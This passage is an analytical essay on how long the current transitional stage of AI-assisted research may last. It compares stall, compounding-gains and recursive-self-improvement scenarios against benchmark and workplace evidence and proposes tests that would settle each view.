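Todd's comparison also covers a single period of rapid progress, when anyone who expected less would have been wrong. The longer record includes early forecasters, such as Good, who expected too much too soon. The recent results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume a sudden slowdown, but they do not show that the present pace will last another decade.

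### Three scenarios for the length of the stage

A forecaster who treats the present as a stage has to say when it will end. A stage that began with the coding agents of 2025 would last about three years if it ended in 2028, but 25 if it ended in 2050, long enough for people to build careers and institutions around it.

Anthropic describes three possible futures, which one can read as rival accounts of how long the stage will last.

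In the first scenario, progress stalls. Curves that look exponential might be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. More computing power and data might not produce good research judgement, so further progress could require a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer. Shortages of chips, energy or grid capacity might also slow progress. The stage would then last until someone removed the obstacle, which could take years or decades. Life would still change a great deal, because businesses have only begun to use the models that already exist. For example, in its first weeks, an Anthropic security project used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and the difficulty now is fixing them fast enough.

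Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve without bending. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since an S-curve also looks exponential before it bends. It shows that progress has not slowed yet, which is more useful for predicting next year than 2035.

In the second scenario, gains compound as AI does most of the development while people set the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this scenario. It continues the transitional stage, and its length depends on how quickly companies can remove bottlenecks such as human code review. Anthropic suggests that finding and fixing these bottlenecks may become an organisation's most important skill.

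The third scenario is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors and progress depends on how much computing power they have and how efficiently they use it. People would mostly oversee and verify the work. Anthropic finds this plausible. The transitional stage would partly continue if people could still catch mistakes that the AI missed, but it would be over in AI research if they only approved the AI's work.

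Even then, it might continue elsewhere. Anthropic points out that however intelligent a system is, it can't learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting, or hold an election before the constitution allows.

Anthropic gives no numerical odds or durations for its scenarios, so almost anything that happens in the next few years would fit one of them. The second scenario could last for decades or lead quickly to the third.

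The scenarios also show why a single expected date can mislead. Suppose a forecaster thinks the stage is equally likely to last two more years or 30. The average is 16, which she considers very unlikely. A safety team that planned for 16 years would be far too late if the stage lasted two, and would probably write rules for the wrong technology if it lasted 30. She would do better to report both possibilities and their odds.

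### Why it could last decades

The best argument for a long transitional stage is that people remain necessary until AI can do every essential part of research, so one persistent weakness is enough to keep them involved. Benchmarks may not reveal such a weakness because they consist of tasks a computer can score, while real work is messier.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on how AI is used inside OpenAI and Google. The tasks that AI completes there are much shorter than benchmark trends imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted, so the gap between the forecasts and real work is widening.

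This is more relevant than another benchmark, but staff choose which tasks to give an AI system. If they give a better model harder tasks of the same length, its success rate may stay flat even if it has improved a lot. Five months is also a short period. Naam makes little use of data from Anthropic, which has not released as much detail as OpenAI, so the comparison leaves out the company where METR found the largest acceleration.

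Possible limits on money and computing power are another reason to expect a long stage. Both have grown enormously alongside AI's capabilities, but Mother Jones notes that this growth may not continue. If it stopped before AI reached the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress would slow, and new chip factories take years to build.

The strongest evidence against this case would be a narrowing gap between AI's performance on real work and on benchmarks. Suppose that, for a year, the length of real research tasks AI can complete inside several companies grew as fast as the benchmark trend, on tasks of similar difficulty. The messiness of real work would then no longer be a good reason to expect a timeline of decades.

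### Why it could last a year or two

The best argument for a short stage assumes only that the recent pace continues. By Lifland and colleagues' straight-line method, that pace would produce a SAR by the end of 2027, and any additional help from better models would bring the date forward. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months.

This argument requires AI systems' research taste to keep improving, and Anthropic thinks it may. AI systems once failed at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, then became good at both, and their judgement about research could improve in the same way. Even if it doesn't, Anthropic argues, researchers who hand over everything except choosing the direction can each steer far more work.

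The comparison with jokes is encouraging but limited. People can quickly tell whether an explanation of a joke is right, and they have written plenty for models to learn from. Finding out whether a research direction was good may take months of experiments, and companies seldom publish the directions they rejected. Models may still learn this judgement from records of their own research, but they have far fewer examples.

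The case for a short timeline also depends on how much research taste is enough. Extending a straight line can predict when AI will reach a given score, but the date means little if reaching that score doesn't show that AI can choose good research. Repeating Kirgis and colleagues' experiment with newer models would be a useful check. If those models still could not write an acceptable paper from an open question, a SAR in 2027 would look much less likely.

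The strongest evidence against a short transitional stage would be AI progress holding a steady pace despite much more automation. Suppose that by the end of 2027 AI leads most of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, but their models still improve at no more than twice the old rate. Something other than the work AI has taken over would then be limiting progress, and it might keep limiting it for a long time.

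A deliberate slowdown would make this test harder to interpret. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no slowdown, while Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If companies agreed to limit training runs in 2027, the stage would last longer, but this would not show that the technology had reached a bottleneck.
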